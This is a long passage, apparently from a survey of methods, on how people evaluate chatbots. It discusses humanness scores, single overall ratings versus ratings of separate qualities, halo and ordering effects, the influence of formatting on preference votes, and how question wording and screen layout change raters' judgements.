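In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) had four students judge whether 60 chatbot outputs and 60 passages from the web sounded human-like. Agreement was substantial, with a kappa above 0.6 for each set, and much higher than the agreement on humanness in Müller and colleagues' film study. But Cheng's annotators already knew the project, and the researchers had chosen texts from across the range of human-likeness, which makes agreement easier.

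The students' judgements served to check an automatic measure called HumT. It uses GPT-2, an older language model, to compare how likely a text is after "He said" or "She said" with how likely it is after "It said". For a text $s$,

$$\text{HumT}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}$$

"Hello!" gets a positive HumT score and computer code a negative one. HumT measures tone, so a formal letter by a real person could score lower than a chatbot's cheerful greeting. Across the chatbot outputs that Cheng and colleagues studied, HumT correlated at 0.87 with a similar measure of social closeness, so a high score often means that the text sounds like a friend or partner talking.

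### Traits people attribute to a chatbot

Researchers often measure attributed traits with items from the Godspeed questionnaire, which Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026), in *CompanionSim*, used these four five-point scales for humanlikeness:

- Fake to natural
- Machinelike to humanlike
- Unconscious to conscious
- Artificial to lifelike

They measured likability separately, with scales such as "unfriendly" to "friendly" and "unpleasant" to "pleasant". This is useful because a chatbot could seem lifelike but unpleasant.

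A rater can call a chatbot "humanlike" without believing it is a person, but what raters mean by "conscious" is less clear. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes, mostly about everyday topics such as food. On a five-point scale, 75% rated it as conscious. But when the researchers asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Participants more often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it responded (23%). The researchers suggest that the rating items may prompt people to endorse traits such as consciousness.

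Their second study, with 2,400 people in six countries, also gives a reason to look at such items separately before averaging them. The researchers gave one version of the chatbot a human name and emoji, an informal tone, varying response times and a warmer manner. Participants rated this version 0.39 points higher on "humanlike" than the plainest version, but their ratings of its consciousness, intelligence and competence did not differ significantly.

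Differences between raters can be larger than this. In the first study, participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave an average "humanlike" rating of 3.98, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. If a team tested one chatbot in Brazil and another in Germany, it could easily mistake a difference between countries for a difference between chatbots.

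Trait ratings also depend on the interface. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) varied the name, picture and writing style of a financial adviser chatbot. Writing style mattered most. With a human name and photo, human-like writing raised perceived human-likeness by 0.41 standard deviations compared with machine-like writing. Researchers comparing models should still keep the name, picture and response speed the same.

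In an identification test, "My sister and I were talking the other day" is evidence that the speaker is human, but the same claim can lower humanness ratings when raters know the speaker is a chatbot. Anthis and colleagues had 3,646 people in four countries read simulated conversations and rate the chatbot in them. Chatbots that claimed to have friends, family or a romantic relationship with the user were rated less humanlike and less likable. Readers who know that a chatbot has no sister have good reason to rate it closer to "fake". People who have chosen a companion chatbot might react differently, since these raters only read the conversations.

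### Does humanness belong in a measure of quality?

Some chatbots need to sound human to serve their purpose. For example, a medical student practising how to break bad news needs a simulated patient that reacts as a person would. A question about humanness can also detect problems that questions about specific aspects might miss. Judges in the Turing tests often sensed that something was wrong but couldn't name it.

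In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study, 76.2% of participants said they would prefer an AI system that was "more" or "much more" humanlike than the one they had just used. In the second, participants sent more messages to the most human-like version than to the plainest one, but they did not entrust it with more points in a game. Reactions also varied by country. Brazilian participants became more inclined to use the AI again, while Japanese participants became less inclined when the chatbot had the human-like design without the extra warmth.

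The main argument against including humanness is that people have faults. *HAL* gives positive weight to typos and to the statement "Sometimes shows impatience and ends the chat quickly with a brief nicety." A developer who treated this score as a measure of quality would reward bad spelling and rudeness. See and colleagues also found that people can enjoy a chatbot without finding it human.

Cheng and colleagues calculated HumT scores for more than 400,000 examples from five datasets in which people chose between two answers to the same request. The preferred answers had a less human-like tone on average in all five. The difference was small, and it was largest in PRISM, where the preferred answers were about 4% less human-like by this measure. Greetings may be an exception, since the preferred ones scored 3% higher, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

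In one of these comparisons, one model answered a request for programming help with "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the other started listing ways to solve the problem. The list was less human-like but more useful, so these comparisons don't show that people disliked the tone itself.

To test tone more directly, Cheng and colleagues trained a model to sound less human and compared it with the original on 500 prompts, with three annotators per prompt. The annotators preferred the less human-like model for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, which isn't a significant difference. Some found the original friendlier and more personable. Others liked the new model's shorter, more informative answers, or objected to an AI that implied it was sorry.

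So the evidence doesn't support a general preference for or against human-like text. The 76.2% who wanted a more humanlike chatbot may have wanted one that followed the conversation better, since people in the study mentioned that most. "Humanlike" covers both that ability and the apologetic manner that some annotators disliked, which is a good reason to ask about understanding, warmth and brevity separately.

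Outside role-play and simulation, humanness scores are better reported alongside quality scores than combined with them, because averaging the two would raise a chatbot's score for pretending to be human, for example by claiming to have a sister.

### What humanness can still distinguish

Developers of voice systems could still measure progress by asking judges whether a speaker is human or machine. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that human judges classified spoken dialogues with 73% accuracy. By contrast, judges may already take a text chatbot with the right persona for a human at least 50% of the time.

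For text, identification questions can still show how much a prompt matters. GPT-4.5's score rose from 36% to 73% when Jones and Bergen gave it a persona, so a score describes a model together with its instructions. Asking judges to find the AI instead of the human may also reveal differences they would otherwise miss, as it did with GPT-5's written answers.

If every chatbot in a study passes for human, a direct comparison can still show which one people find more human. The judges' reasons are then more useful than the ranking, because they point to different faults. A judge might say that a chatbot was "too formal" or that it "kept avoiding my questions", but only avoiding questions is clearly a problem in a chatbot that nobody expects to be a person.

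## Should raters be asked for one overall judgement or for several qualities?

Asking for one overall judgement is a quick way to find out which chatbot people prefer, but it doesn't show why, and the meaning of "overall quality" varies a good deal between studies. Asking about several qualities can show why, if raters manage to judge each one separately. A researcher who then averages humanness into a quality score decides how much humanness should count, whereas an overall question leaves that decision to each rater.

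### Four versions of "overall quality"

*On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) describes the ratings that Amazon collected from people who talked to the Alexa Prize chatbots, known as socialbots. For *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020), dialogue researchers rated single responses. For *ComperDial*, six trained research assistants rated both single responses and whole dialogues. Chatbot Arena, a public website now called LMArena, lets visitors send a message to two unnamed language models and vote for the answer they prefer.

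| Evaluation | Overall question | Who answers | What raters are likely to weigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa Prize | "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" (1 to 5 stars) | the participant | whether they would want another conversation |
| Mehri and Eskenazi | "Given your answers above, what is your overall impression of this utterance?" (1 to 5) | a reader | the five qualities they have just rated |
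| *ComperDial* | overall quality, where 5 "feels like you are talking to an actual human" | a reader | six listed aspects, especially humanness |
| Chatbot Arena | a vote between two answers, with no definition of "better" | the participant | whatever matters to them |

Papers report the Alexa Prize question in different words. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) gives it as "how much would you like to speak to this socialbot again?", while *Ericson* (2023) describes a rating of satisfaction with the conversation, from "poor" to "excellent". Wanting another conversation is different from being satisfied with the last one. Amazon may have changed the wording over the years, or the teams may have paraphrased it.

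This could partly explain why Finch and Choi's reader agreed so little with the Alexa Prize participants. The reader judged the quality of each conversation, while the participants probably said how they felt about talking to the chatbot again. The rating was also optional, and *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020) notes that only some users gave one. If bored users tended to leave without rating, the averages are too high.

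Mehri and Eskenazi's scale focuses raters on flaws. A 4 means a good response with "a key flaw", and a 5 means a good response without any strong flaws. An excellent reply and a good one can therefore both get full marks.

*ComperDial* tells raters to consider fluency, consistency, coherence, engagingness, humanness and whether the speaker fits an invented biography. It cites See and colleagues' finding that a chatbot doesn't have to seem human to be enjoyable, but defines the top score by humanness, arguing that realism should be a goal for chatbots as it is for computer graphics. This leaves it unclear how raters should score a witty, helpful reply that obviously came from a machine.

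Overall scores also depend on whether raters judge a chatbot's responses individually or as a set. In one *ComperDial* dialogue, a chatbot's responses averaged 3.76 individually but scored 3.00 as a set. Another chatbot's responses averaged 2.86 individually and scored 3.67 as a set. *ComperDial* found that some chatbots gave informative but always lengthy replies, which raters minded more when they saw several together.

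### The case for one question

A single overall question takes little of the rater's time and can capture qualities that the researcher forgot to list. It also lets raters differ about what matters, which a fixed set of weights for separate qualities would not. When Mehri and Eskenazi used a regression to estimate how much each of five raters valued each quality, one put the most emphasis on naturalness, while another cared more about the use of facts.

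Asking about a particular aspect may also add little to a ranking. Venkatesh and colleagues recruited more than 2,000 Alexa users to rate over 10,000 conversations for engagement. The recruits' average rating was 2.4, compared with 3.0 from ordinary users answering the standard question, but the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.93. The share of incoherent responses correlated with the ordinary ratings at -0.88. The researchers suspect that people rate more harshly when they scrutinise engagement, although the recruits may also have been harsher raters.

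When researchers choose the weights themselves, the overall score can end up further from what users think. Venkatesh's team combined ten measures into one score, for example by giving a socialbot a point for each measure on which it came within the margin of error of the two top-rated socialbots. The combined score correlated at only 0.66 with user ratings, even though those ratings were among the ten measures. This isn't necessarily a failure, because the team wanted to reward things that user ratings might miss, such as covering many topics, but it does mean that the combined score was a poor substitute for asking users.

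The drawback of a single overall rating is that it is noisy. The Alexa Prize ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 on a five-point scale, slightly more than the 1.41 expected if every user picked a number at random. Venkatesh and colleagues found low agreement between users, probably, they say, because one person gives five stars to a socialbot for being funny while another finds it ignorant. Amazon could average hundreds of thousands of ratings, but with only 50 per chatbot, the difference between two chatbots' averages would have a standard error of 0.3 points. That is almost as large as the 0.4 points by which the socialbots improved as a group before the finals.

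A five-point score can also hide raters' preferences. In five user studies, people often gave several socialbots the same score but could still rank them clearly. The researchers took this as a reason to collect more detailed measures, but it is at least as good a reason to ask for a pairwise comparison.

### What a single score hides

Two chatbots can get similar overall scores for different reasons. In Mehri and Eskenazi's study, two older chatbots averaged 3.47 and 3.25 overall. The first was better at continuing the conversation (2.49 against 2.18 out of 3), but the second was more interesting (2.56 against 2.29), so their developers would need to fix different things. An update that made the first chatbot livelier but less attentive might leave its overall score unchanged, and its developers would wrongly conclude that the update had no effect.

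An overall judgement can also hide differences between more recent models. Petrova and colleagues used a pilot study and factor analysis, which identifies groups of answers that rise and fall together, to choose four aspects: task performance; communication style; fluidity of interaction; and trust, ethics and safety. They then added an "Overall Winner" question. Grok 3 and Magistral Medium were too close overall to separate with confidence, but Grok 3 ranked second for task performance and eighth for fluidity, while Magistral Medium ranked second for fluidity and lower for task performance.

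Differences between raters can also cancel out. Magistral Medium ranked first overall among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. When raters decide how much each quality counts, the ranking depends on who they are, so researchers need to report the raters' ages or adjust for them, as Petrova's team did.

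The strongest reason to ask about some aspects separately is that raters may otherwise not notice them. Petrova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues, which found that human feedback under-represents factual errors and that an assertive tone influences it. A chatbot that confidently gives wrong dates could score well on an overall question if the raters don't know the correct dates.

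### Halo effects and the order of the questions

Raters asked about eight aspects of a chatbot may not judge each one separately, because a halo effect can make all their answers reflect one general impression. Someone who likes a chatbot's jokes may also rate it as more consistent without checking for contradictions. A researcher who uses the scores to diagnose specific weaknesses will then be misled.

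Correlated scores don't prove a halo effect, because qualities can really occur together. For example, a reply that makes no sense is rarely a good continuation of the conversation. To tell the difference, researchers need something besides the ratings, such as a count of contradictions, or conversations they have altered in only one respect.

Mehri and Eskenazi tried to prevent the problem by telling raters that their answer on one quality "should not influence the other metrics". For example, raters were to ignore grammatical errors when deciding whether a response was interesting. The instruction is sensible but hard to follow, and the study had no comparison group without it.

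The order of the questions probably matters too. Mehri and Eskenazi asked the overall question last and referred raters back to their earlier answers. This encourages a careful summary, but it also steers raters towards the listed qualities. A rater who disliked a response for being smug would have had no earlier question in which to record that, and might feel that a low overall score contradicted five good marks.

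For whole dialogues, *ComperDial* reverses this order, so raters give an overall score first and then explain low scores. Questions about reasons can't influence the overall score, but raters may rationalise it afterwards, and they don't record the strengths of good dialogues.

Neither study tried both orders on the same material, so we can't tell from them how large the effect of order is. Researchers who mainly want an unprompted preference have good reason to ask for it first. If they mainly want independent ratings of each quality, they can have different people answer different questions, which avoids order effects.

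### Can five aspects account for the overall score?

Mehri and Eskenazi's study shows how a high correlation between aspects and overall quality can arise. Their raters were six dialogue researchers rather than crowdworkers, partly because the instructions were long. In a pilot round, each researcher rated 30 responses. The team then calculated agreement on each question, discussed the results and revised the instructions. For example, they changed the question about maintaining context from a two-point to a three-point scale.

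Three of the researchers then rated the same 660 responses, some written by chatbots and some by people. Of these, 360 continued conversations from Topical-Chat, a dataset about general knowledge, and 300 continued conversations from PersonaChat, in which speakers have invented biographies. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Quality and scale | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat |
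|---|---|---|
| Understandable (0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Natural (1 to 3) | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Maintains context (1 to 3) | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Interesting (1 to 3) | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Uses the given fact (0 to 1) | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Raters agreed most on whether a response used a particular fact, which they could check directly. The low agreement figure for understandability in PersonaChat is less worrying than it looks, because raters gave the same answer most of the time, finding at least 92% of every speaker's responses understandable.

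The high agreement on overall quality is more surprising, since Mehri and Eskenazi deliberately gave looser instructions for that question. They suggest that ambiguities about particular qualities matter less when people give a general impression. But there are other possible reasons. The responses ranged from poor machine output averaging 2.29 to human replies averaging 4.80, so many of the judgements were easy. A five-point scale can also record finer differences than a yes/no question. And the raters had just answered five carefully defined questions, which would have made their overall judgements more alike. Ordinary Alexa users, who had no such preparation, agreed much less. Ryan Lowe and colleagues nevertheless kept only an overall score when they collected ratings for an automatic metric in 2017.

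Mehri and Eskenazi then predicted the overall score from the other five. The predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.97, which they take as evidence that the five qualities cover everything important. That conclusion is too strong, because the same people rated both the five qualities and the conversation overall, and the wording told them to base the overall score on the qualities. The result shows that these raters were consistent with their earlier answers. Raters who had never seen the list might have cared about something else.

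A regression of this kind usually also assumes that each quality adds a fixed amount to the total. That assumption is doubtful for conversation, because an incomprehensible reply gains nothing from containing an interesting fact. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026), which studies evaluation in fields such as peer review, shows that assuming fixed weights can distort both the ranking of items and the apparent importance of each criterion. On its real-world datasets, much of the variation in overall judgements couldn't be explained by any function of the criteria scores.

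### Counting behaviours instead of rating qualities

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) tested ABC-Eval, an alternative to scores. Raters read each chatbot response and use 16 yes/no labels to record whether it shows specific behaviours. Some labels are for faults, such as the chatbot ignoring the user, contradicting itself or contradicting common knowledge. Others are for neutral or desirable behaviours, such as following up on what the user said or changing the topic.

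Forty-six undergraduates held 400 conversations with four chatbots, 100 with each chatbot, averaging about 30 messages each. After talking to two chatbots, each student rated both conversations on the eight aspects from Finch and Choi's survey, including overall quality, and chose the better conversation on each aspect. Experienced annotators from a commercial platform then read and evaluated the same conversations, using the four methods in the table. A second annotator repeated the work for 100 conversations so that the researchers could measure agreement.

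| Method | What readers did | How the questions were grouped | Median minutes per conversation | Chatbot pairs separated, out of 6 (average per label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour labels | yes/no for each response, 16 behaviours | eight tasks of one to four labels | 25.6 | 3.3 |
| Turn-level Likert | 1 to 5 for each response, eight aspects | eight tasks of one aspect | 19.9 | 3.3 |
| Dialogue-level Likert | 1 to 5 for the conversation, eight aspects | one task | 2.8 | 2.3 |
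| Pairwise comparison | choice between two conversations, eight aspects | one task | 4.4 for a pair | 0.8 |

Annotators agreed more on most behaviour labels than on most of the ratings and comparisons. Training may partly explain this. For each behaviour task, annotators worked through three practice conversations, saw their mistakes explained, and could continue only if they did well on the third. The paper describes no such training for the other methods.

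The pilots also suggest that asking for too many labels at once reduces agreement between raters. In the first, raters applied four to nine labels per task, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.18. They complained that they couldn't keep track of so many labels. After the team split the work into smaller tasks, alpha among graduate-level raters rose from 0.39 to 0.50. The conversations and instructions had also changed, so the smaller tasks may not explain the whole rise.

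Finch and colleagues predicted the students' overall ratings from the annotators' answers, so no one supplied both sides of the prediction, which had been a weakness of the earlier study. Together, the behaviour labels explained more of the variation in overall quality than any of the other methods did. The sixteen labels could fit the data better than the seven aspects simply because there were more of them, but the researchers selected predictors with a measure that penalises extra ones.

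The students' ratings were most closely related to emotional understanding, relevance, consistency and common sense. Labels about knowledge, including the one for false facts, predicted the ratings poorly. Yet the false-facts label was the only one that separated all six pairs of chatbots. The chatbots clearly differed in accuracy, but the students may not have noticed or cared, so a team that asked only about overall quality could have chosen a chatbot that made things up.

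Most of the behaviour labels that predicted quality well added information that the others lacked, as did the turn-level ratings. The dialogue-level ratings and comparisons overlapped much more, and Finch and colleagues conclude that judgements of whole dialogues may be unsuitable for measuring separate aspects.

A halo effect could also have produced the overlap. A single reader answered all eight dialogue-level questions about a conversation in one sitting, whereas the turn-level questions were separate tasks, usually done by different people. To test this, researchers would need to give each dialogue-level question about a conversation to a different reader.

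On average, the behaviour labels were no more sensitive to differences between chatbots than turn-level ratings, but they did better on some qualities. The self-contradiction label separated five pairs of chatbots, while consistency ratings separated two, whether readers rated each response or the whole conversation. For relevance, ratings did as well as the labels or slightly better. The overall-quality question separated four pairs when readers rated each response, but only one when they rated or compared whole conversations.

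These figures compare equal numbers of conversations (32 per chatbot), which favours the turn-level methods. Each conversation contained about 15 chatbot responses, so readers using those methods gave many more judgements and took much longer. Applying the final set of behaviour labels took 15.2 minutes per conversation. Holding a conversation took another eight minutes, so a team could collect and rate two conversations with the dialogue-level questions in the time needed for one with the behaviour labels.

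Rating several qualities takes longer, but it shows developers what to fix, which an average overall score, such as 3.5, would not. Between 15% and 20% of the chatbots' responses contradicted common knowledge, or two to three in a typical conversation. About 10% ignored the user, while under 1% were hard to understand. For these chatbots, which are now several years old, making sentences clearer would have achieved little.

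The study covered only four chatbots and one group of raters. Crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk often failed the training, so the method may be difficult to use with cheaper raters. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) had GPT-3.5 apply nine of the labels, but it performed worse than human raters. Current models might do much better.

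Finch and colleagues think a Likert rating of the whole dialogue may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality, and suggest adding whichever behaviour labels suit the study's purpose.

### What decides a preference vote?

When voters give no reasons, researchers can only look for patterns in the votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) does this with 137,293 votes in French from Compar:IA, a French government website that works much like Chatbot Arena. Users could continue the conversation before voting, but 89% of the votes came after a single message, so these "overall" votes are mostly judgements of one response.

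The researchers estimated the strength of each model while also allowing for differences in presentation:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \Delta_f\Big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between their answers on a feature such as length, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability.

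With all the features included, a difference of one standard deviation in vocabulary variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold text and 8.3% for length. These associations are modest, since an 11% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning between two equally strong models from 50% to 52.6%. But some models use much more formatting than others in every answer, so the effect on the ranking was large. After the adjustment, 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places. GPT-5.3, which writes more concisely, rose 43 places, and the heavily formatted gpt-oss-120b fell 48.

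The adjusted ranking is not necessarily fairer. Bold text may sway voters, but it may also make a good answer's main points easier to find, and a longer answer may be more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven tests of ability. Adjusting for formatting made the match slightly worse on all seven, although none of the differences was statistically clear. They recommend publishing both rankings.

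The association with bold text was also weaker in longer conversations, at 15.8% after a single message and 3.1% after several, while the association with vocabulary variety changed little. Formatting might influence people less as they read more, but users chose whether to continue, so those who did may have differed from the start.

Another approach is to infer the reasons behind each vote. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) sorts preferences into 21 categories and produces a separate Chatbot Arena ranking for each. This recovers some of the detail a single vote leaves out. But the inferred reason may not be the voter's own, and the reason a voter gives can also be wrong, since someone who preferred an answer for its layout might well say it was more accurate.

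Researchers could learn more by combining the two approaches in an experiment. They could show people the same answer with and without bold text, then ask some to vote for the better version and others to rate each version's clarity and accuracy. If the bold version won more votes and people found its main points faster, the formatting would be part of the answer's quality. If people also rated the bold version as more accurate, that would be a halo effect, because both versions state the same facts.

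## How much does a change of wording change the ratings?

Changing a few words in a question can noticeably change how much raters agree and how high their average rating is. Few experiments have tested whether it also changes which chatbot is rated best. Many studies change the examples or the answer scale at the same time as the wording, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the wording.

### Two ways of asking about specificity

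Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, collected human ratings of replies to Twitter conversations to train an automatic metric. They first tested their questions in two trials, each with 18 crowdworkers who all rated the same 40 replies from ten conversations. The answers ran from 1 to 5, except for the last question in the second trial, which was yes/no.

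| Quality | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | "How appropriate is the response overall?" | unchanged |
| Topicality | "How on-topic is the response?" | unchanged |
| Specificity | "How specific is the response to some context?" | "How common is the response?" |
| Background | "How much background information is required to understand the context?" | "Does the context make sense?" |

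In Lowe and colleagues' first trial, kappa for specificity was only 0.12. They suspected that the term was too hard to understand, so they instead asked how common the reply was, and kappa rose to 0.31. They concluded that a question's wording has a large effect on agreement.

That may be right, but they also rewrote their description of the question and gave more intuitive examples, and either change could have helped. "Common" is also not the exact opposite of "specific". "Did you water them?" is a common thing to say about drooping plants, but it is specific to the tomato grower's problem. Cleverbot's "Daniel I like frites" is neither common nor specific. Raters may have agreed more because commonness is easier to judge, in which case the new question measures specificity no better than the old one.

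The small number of raters is another reason for caution. Lowe and colleagues took the median kappa across all 153 possible pairs of their 18 raters. Five careless raters would affect 75 of those pairs, so replacing a few people could have changed the result considerably.

Kappa was 0.63 for the overall question and 0.57 for topicality. The median in the main study was also 0.63, but only after the team removed raters with a kappa below 0.2, so it is unclear how well an unfiltered group would agree. Kappa was lowest for the background question, at 0.05. When the team replaced it with a yes/no question, most pairs of raters had a kappa either above 0.9 or below 0.1. This split may be due more to how kappa is calculated than to the raters, because each person answered the question only ten times. If one rater says that all ten conversations make sense and another says that nine do, they agree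 90% of the time, but their kappa is 0.

Lowe and colleagues found that putting the overall question on its own page, before the others, raised agreement slightly, but they give no figure. They eventually kept only that question. Topicality added little information because its correlation with the overall score was 0.72, and agreement on the other two questions was too low.

### Averages, agreement and rankings

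The trials by Lowe and colleagues are evidence about how wording affects agreement. A new wording can also change the average rating or the ranking of the systems, and any of the three can change without the others.

Suppose chatbot A averages 3.8 and chatbot B averages 3.4 when raters judge how "interesting" they are. If the researcher asks how "fascinating" they are instead, both averages might drop by a point. A would still lead by 0.4, and raters could agree with each other as much as before. A clearer definition of "interesting" might stop some raters from guessing, which would raise agreement even if the averages stayed the same.

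The ranking changes only if the new wording affects one chatbot more than the other. If chatbot A is interesting because it tells jokes and chatbot B because it knows a lot, asking how "informative" they are instead of how "interesting" could put B ahead.

A shift in the average rating matters mainly to someone comparing results between papers. Lower agreement between raters means a study needs more ratings. A change in the ranking of chatbots is the most serious effect, because two careful teams who worded the question differently could recommend different chatbots.

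### What opinion polls show

Survey researchers have studied question wording since at least the 1940s, often by randomly splitting a sample in half and giving each half a different version. Their results mostly concern averages, such as the percentage of people who say yes.

People are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. In an experiment that Rugg published in 1941, 62% of Americans said that the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said that it should forbid them. The two answers have the same practical consequence, but "forbid" sounds harsher. Raters could likewise complain less about a chatbot's reply when asked whether it was "unacceptable" than when asked whether it was "acceptable". The participant version of SSA's specificity question makes a similar change, since participants mark the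 replies that were not specific.

People also tend to agree with statements regardless of content. Schuman and Presser (1981) describe a survey in which 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime. In another group, 57% agreed with the opposite statement. If the groups held the same views, at least 17% of people would have agreed with both. When a third group had to choose between the two explanations, 46% blamed individuals.

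Chatbot questionnaires often use statements of this kind, such as "The advice given by the chatbot seemed credible". A habit of agreeing would raise every chatbot's score, but it would change their ranking only if some chatbots had more agreeable raters or the habit affected some chatbots more than others. Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, warn that researchers who evaluate computer-written text have largely overlooked such biases.

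Earlier questions can change the answers to later ones. Hyman and Sheatsley (1950) reported a survey about whether the United States should let in reporters from communist countries. About 36% of people said yes when this question came first, but 73% said yes when it followed a question about whether communist countries should let in American reporters, presumably because they wanted to be consistent. A rater who has just excused a person's dull reply might feel a similar pressure to excuse a chatbot's.

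The order of the answers matters too. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) found that people choosing from a printed list were more likely to pick items near the top. Researchers who use pairwise comparisons can guard against this by randomising which speaker appears first.

Even the numbers on a scale can affect its meaning. Schwarz and colleagues (1991) asked Germans how successful they had been in life, on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose one of the lowest six points. When it ran from −5 to 5, only 13% did. People apparently took 0 to mean a lack of success and −5 to mean outright failure. Converting engagingness scores from one scale to another by arithmetic alone assumes that the numbers don't change how raters interpret the scale.

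### Two questions in one

A double-barrelled item asks about two things but allows only one answer. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, included one in a study of 312 people who used either a friendly chatbot or a direct, task-focused one to find an embassy on a map. Afterwards, participants rated the statement "The conversation felt natural and human-like" from 1 to 7. Someone who found the conversation smooth but obviously robotic had no good way to answer, and that reaction was quite likely because the chatbot's icon was a robot.

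Ratings of this item did not differ significantly between the two chatbots. But on a 19-item questionnaire about satisfaction with the conversation, the friendly chatbot scored 101.9 and the direct one 95.9 on a scale from 19 to 133, a statistically significant difference.

The double-barrelled wording is one possible explanation, since friendliness might have made the chatbot seem more human but less natural for a navigation task. However, the same study had an item about only one thing, "NAVI helped me solve the task effectively", and its ratings didn't differ significantly either. Two other differences could also explain the result. A total of 19 answers is less noisy than a single answer, and the questionnaire includes some negative statements, which the researchers scored in reverse, so a habit of agreeing partly cancels out. To measure the effect of the wording, the researchers would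 need to ask some participants about naturalness and human-likeness separately.

A question can ask about several qualities at once even without an "and". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal the problem, because each rater could give the same answer every time. Asking how "informative" a chatbot is would probably raise agreement between raters, but it could also change the ranking, because chatbots would no longer get credit for being supportive.

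### Asking about qualities together or separately

Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, kept the words of their questions the same and changed how they presented them. They used 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences, with three crowdworkers rating each output. The questions were:

- **Informativeness:** "Does the utterance provide all the useful information from the meaning representation?" (the meaning representation is the input data)
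- **Naturalness:** "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?"
- **Quality:** a request to rate the sentence as a whole, considering its grammar, fluency, adequacy and anything else that matters

Novikova and colleagues compared having raters answer all three questions in a single task with giving each question its own task. They also compared answer formats, including a six-point Likert scale and magnitude estimation. In magnitude estimation, raters see a reference sentence with a fixed score and score other sentences in proportion to it, so a sentence that seems twice as good gets twice the score. RankME adds a direct comparison by having raters score the outputs of all three systems together.

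The table shows agreement between raters as an intraclass correlation, a measure for numerical ratings. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and values around 0 mean almost none.

| Question | Likert, together | Likert, separate | RankME, together | RankME, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Quality | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

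Separating the questions greatly raised agreement on quality in both formats. It also removed the correlation between naturalness and quality, which fell from 0.54 to −0.01 on the Likert scale. That drop may not be due only to a weaker halo effect, because Novikova and colleagues also hid the input data from raters who judged naturalness on its own, so those raters couldn't mark a sentence down for leaving something out.

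The correlation between informativeness and quality rose instead, from 0.00 to 0.54 on the Likert scale and from 0.55 to 0.74 with RankME. Raters saw the input data for both questions. They may have agreed more about quality because they had come to judge it more narrowly, mainly by checking the sentence against the data, which is easier than weighing up several qualities. Raters were supposed to consider fluency too, but their quality ratings had almost no correlation with the naturalness ratings.

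Novikova and colleagues give rankings only for the separate tasks, so we can't tell whether separating the questions changed the order of the systems. In their results, the answer format affected whether a difference was detectable, but it didn't reverse the order. With RankME, all three systems differed significantly in quality, but on the Likert scale the top two were tied. Both formats put the same system last. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports that the public competition these systems came from also used RankME for 20 systems and a baseline, again with separate questions about quality and naturalness.

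### The effect of the screen

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, found that screen layout can change average ratings even when the definitions stay the same. They randomly assigned 917 American crowdworkers to one of five layouts and had them label tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Three people labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets in each layout.

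| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

People used each label least when both were on one screen, probably because it's easy to leave a box unticked without thinking, while on a separate screen people have to decide. The same could happen when raters tick off a chatbot's faults from a list. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is also the most common layout, because it needs the fewest clicks.

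People who labelled all the tweets for one quality and then went through them again for the other used the second label less than people who had begun with it. Kern and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have made the second batch of labels worse. They also cite a 2022 study by Beck and colleagues, in which people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

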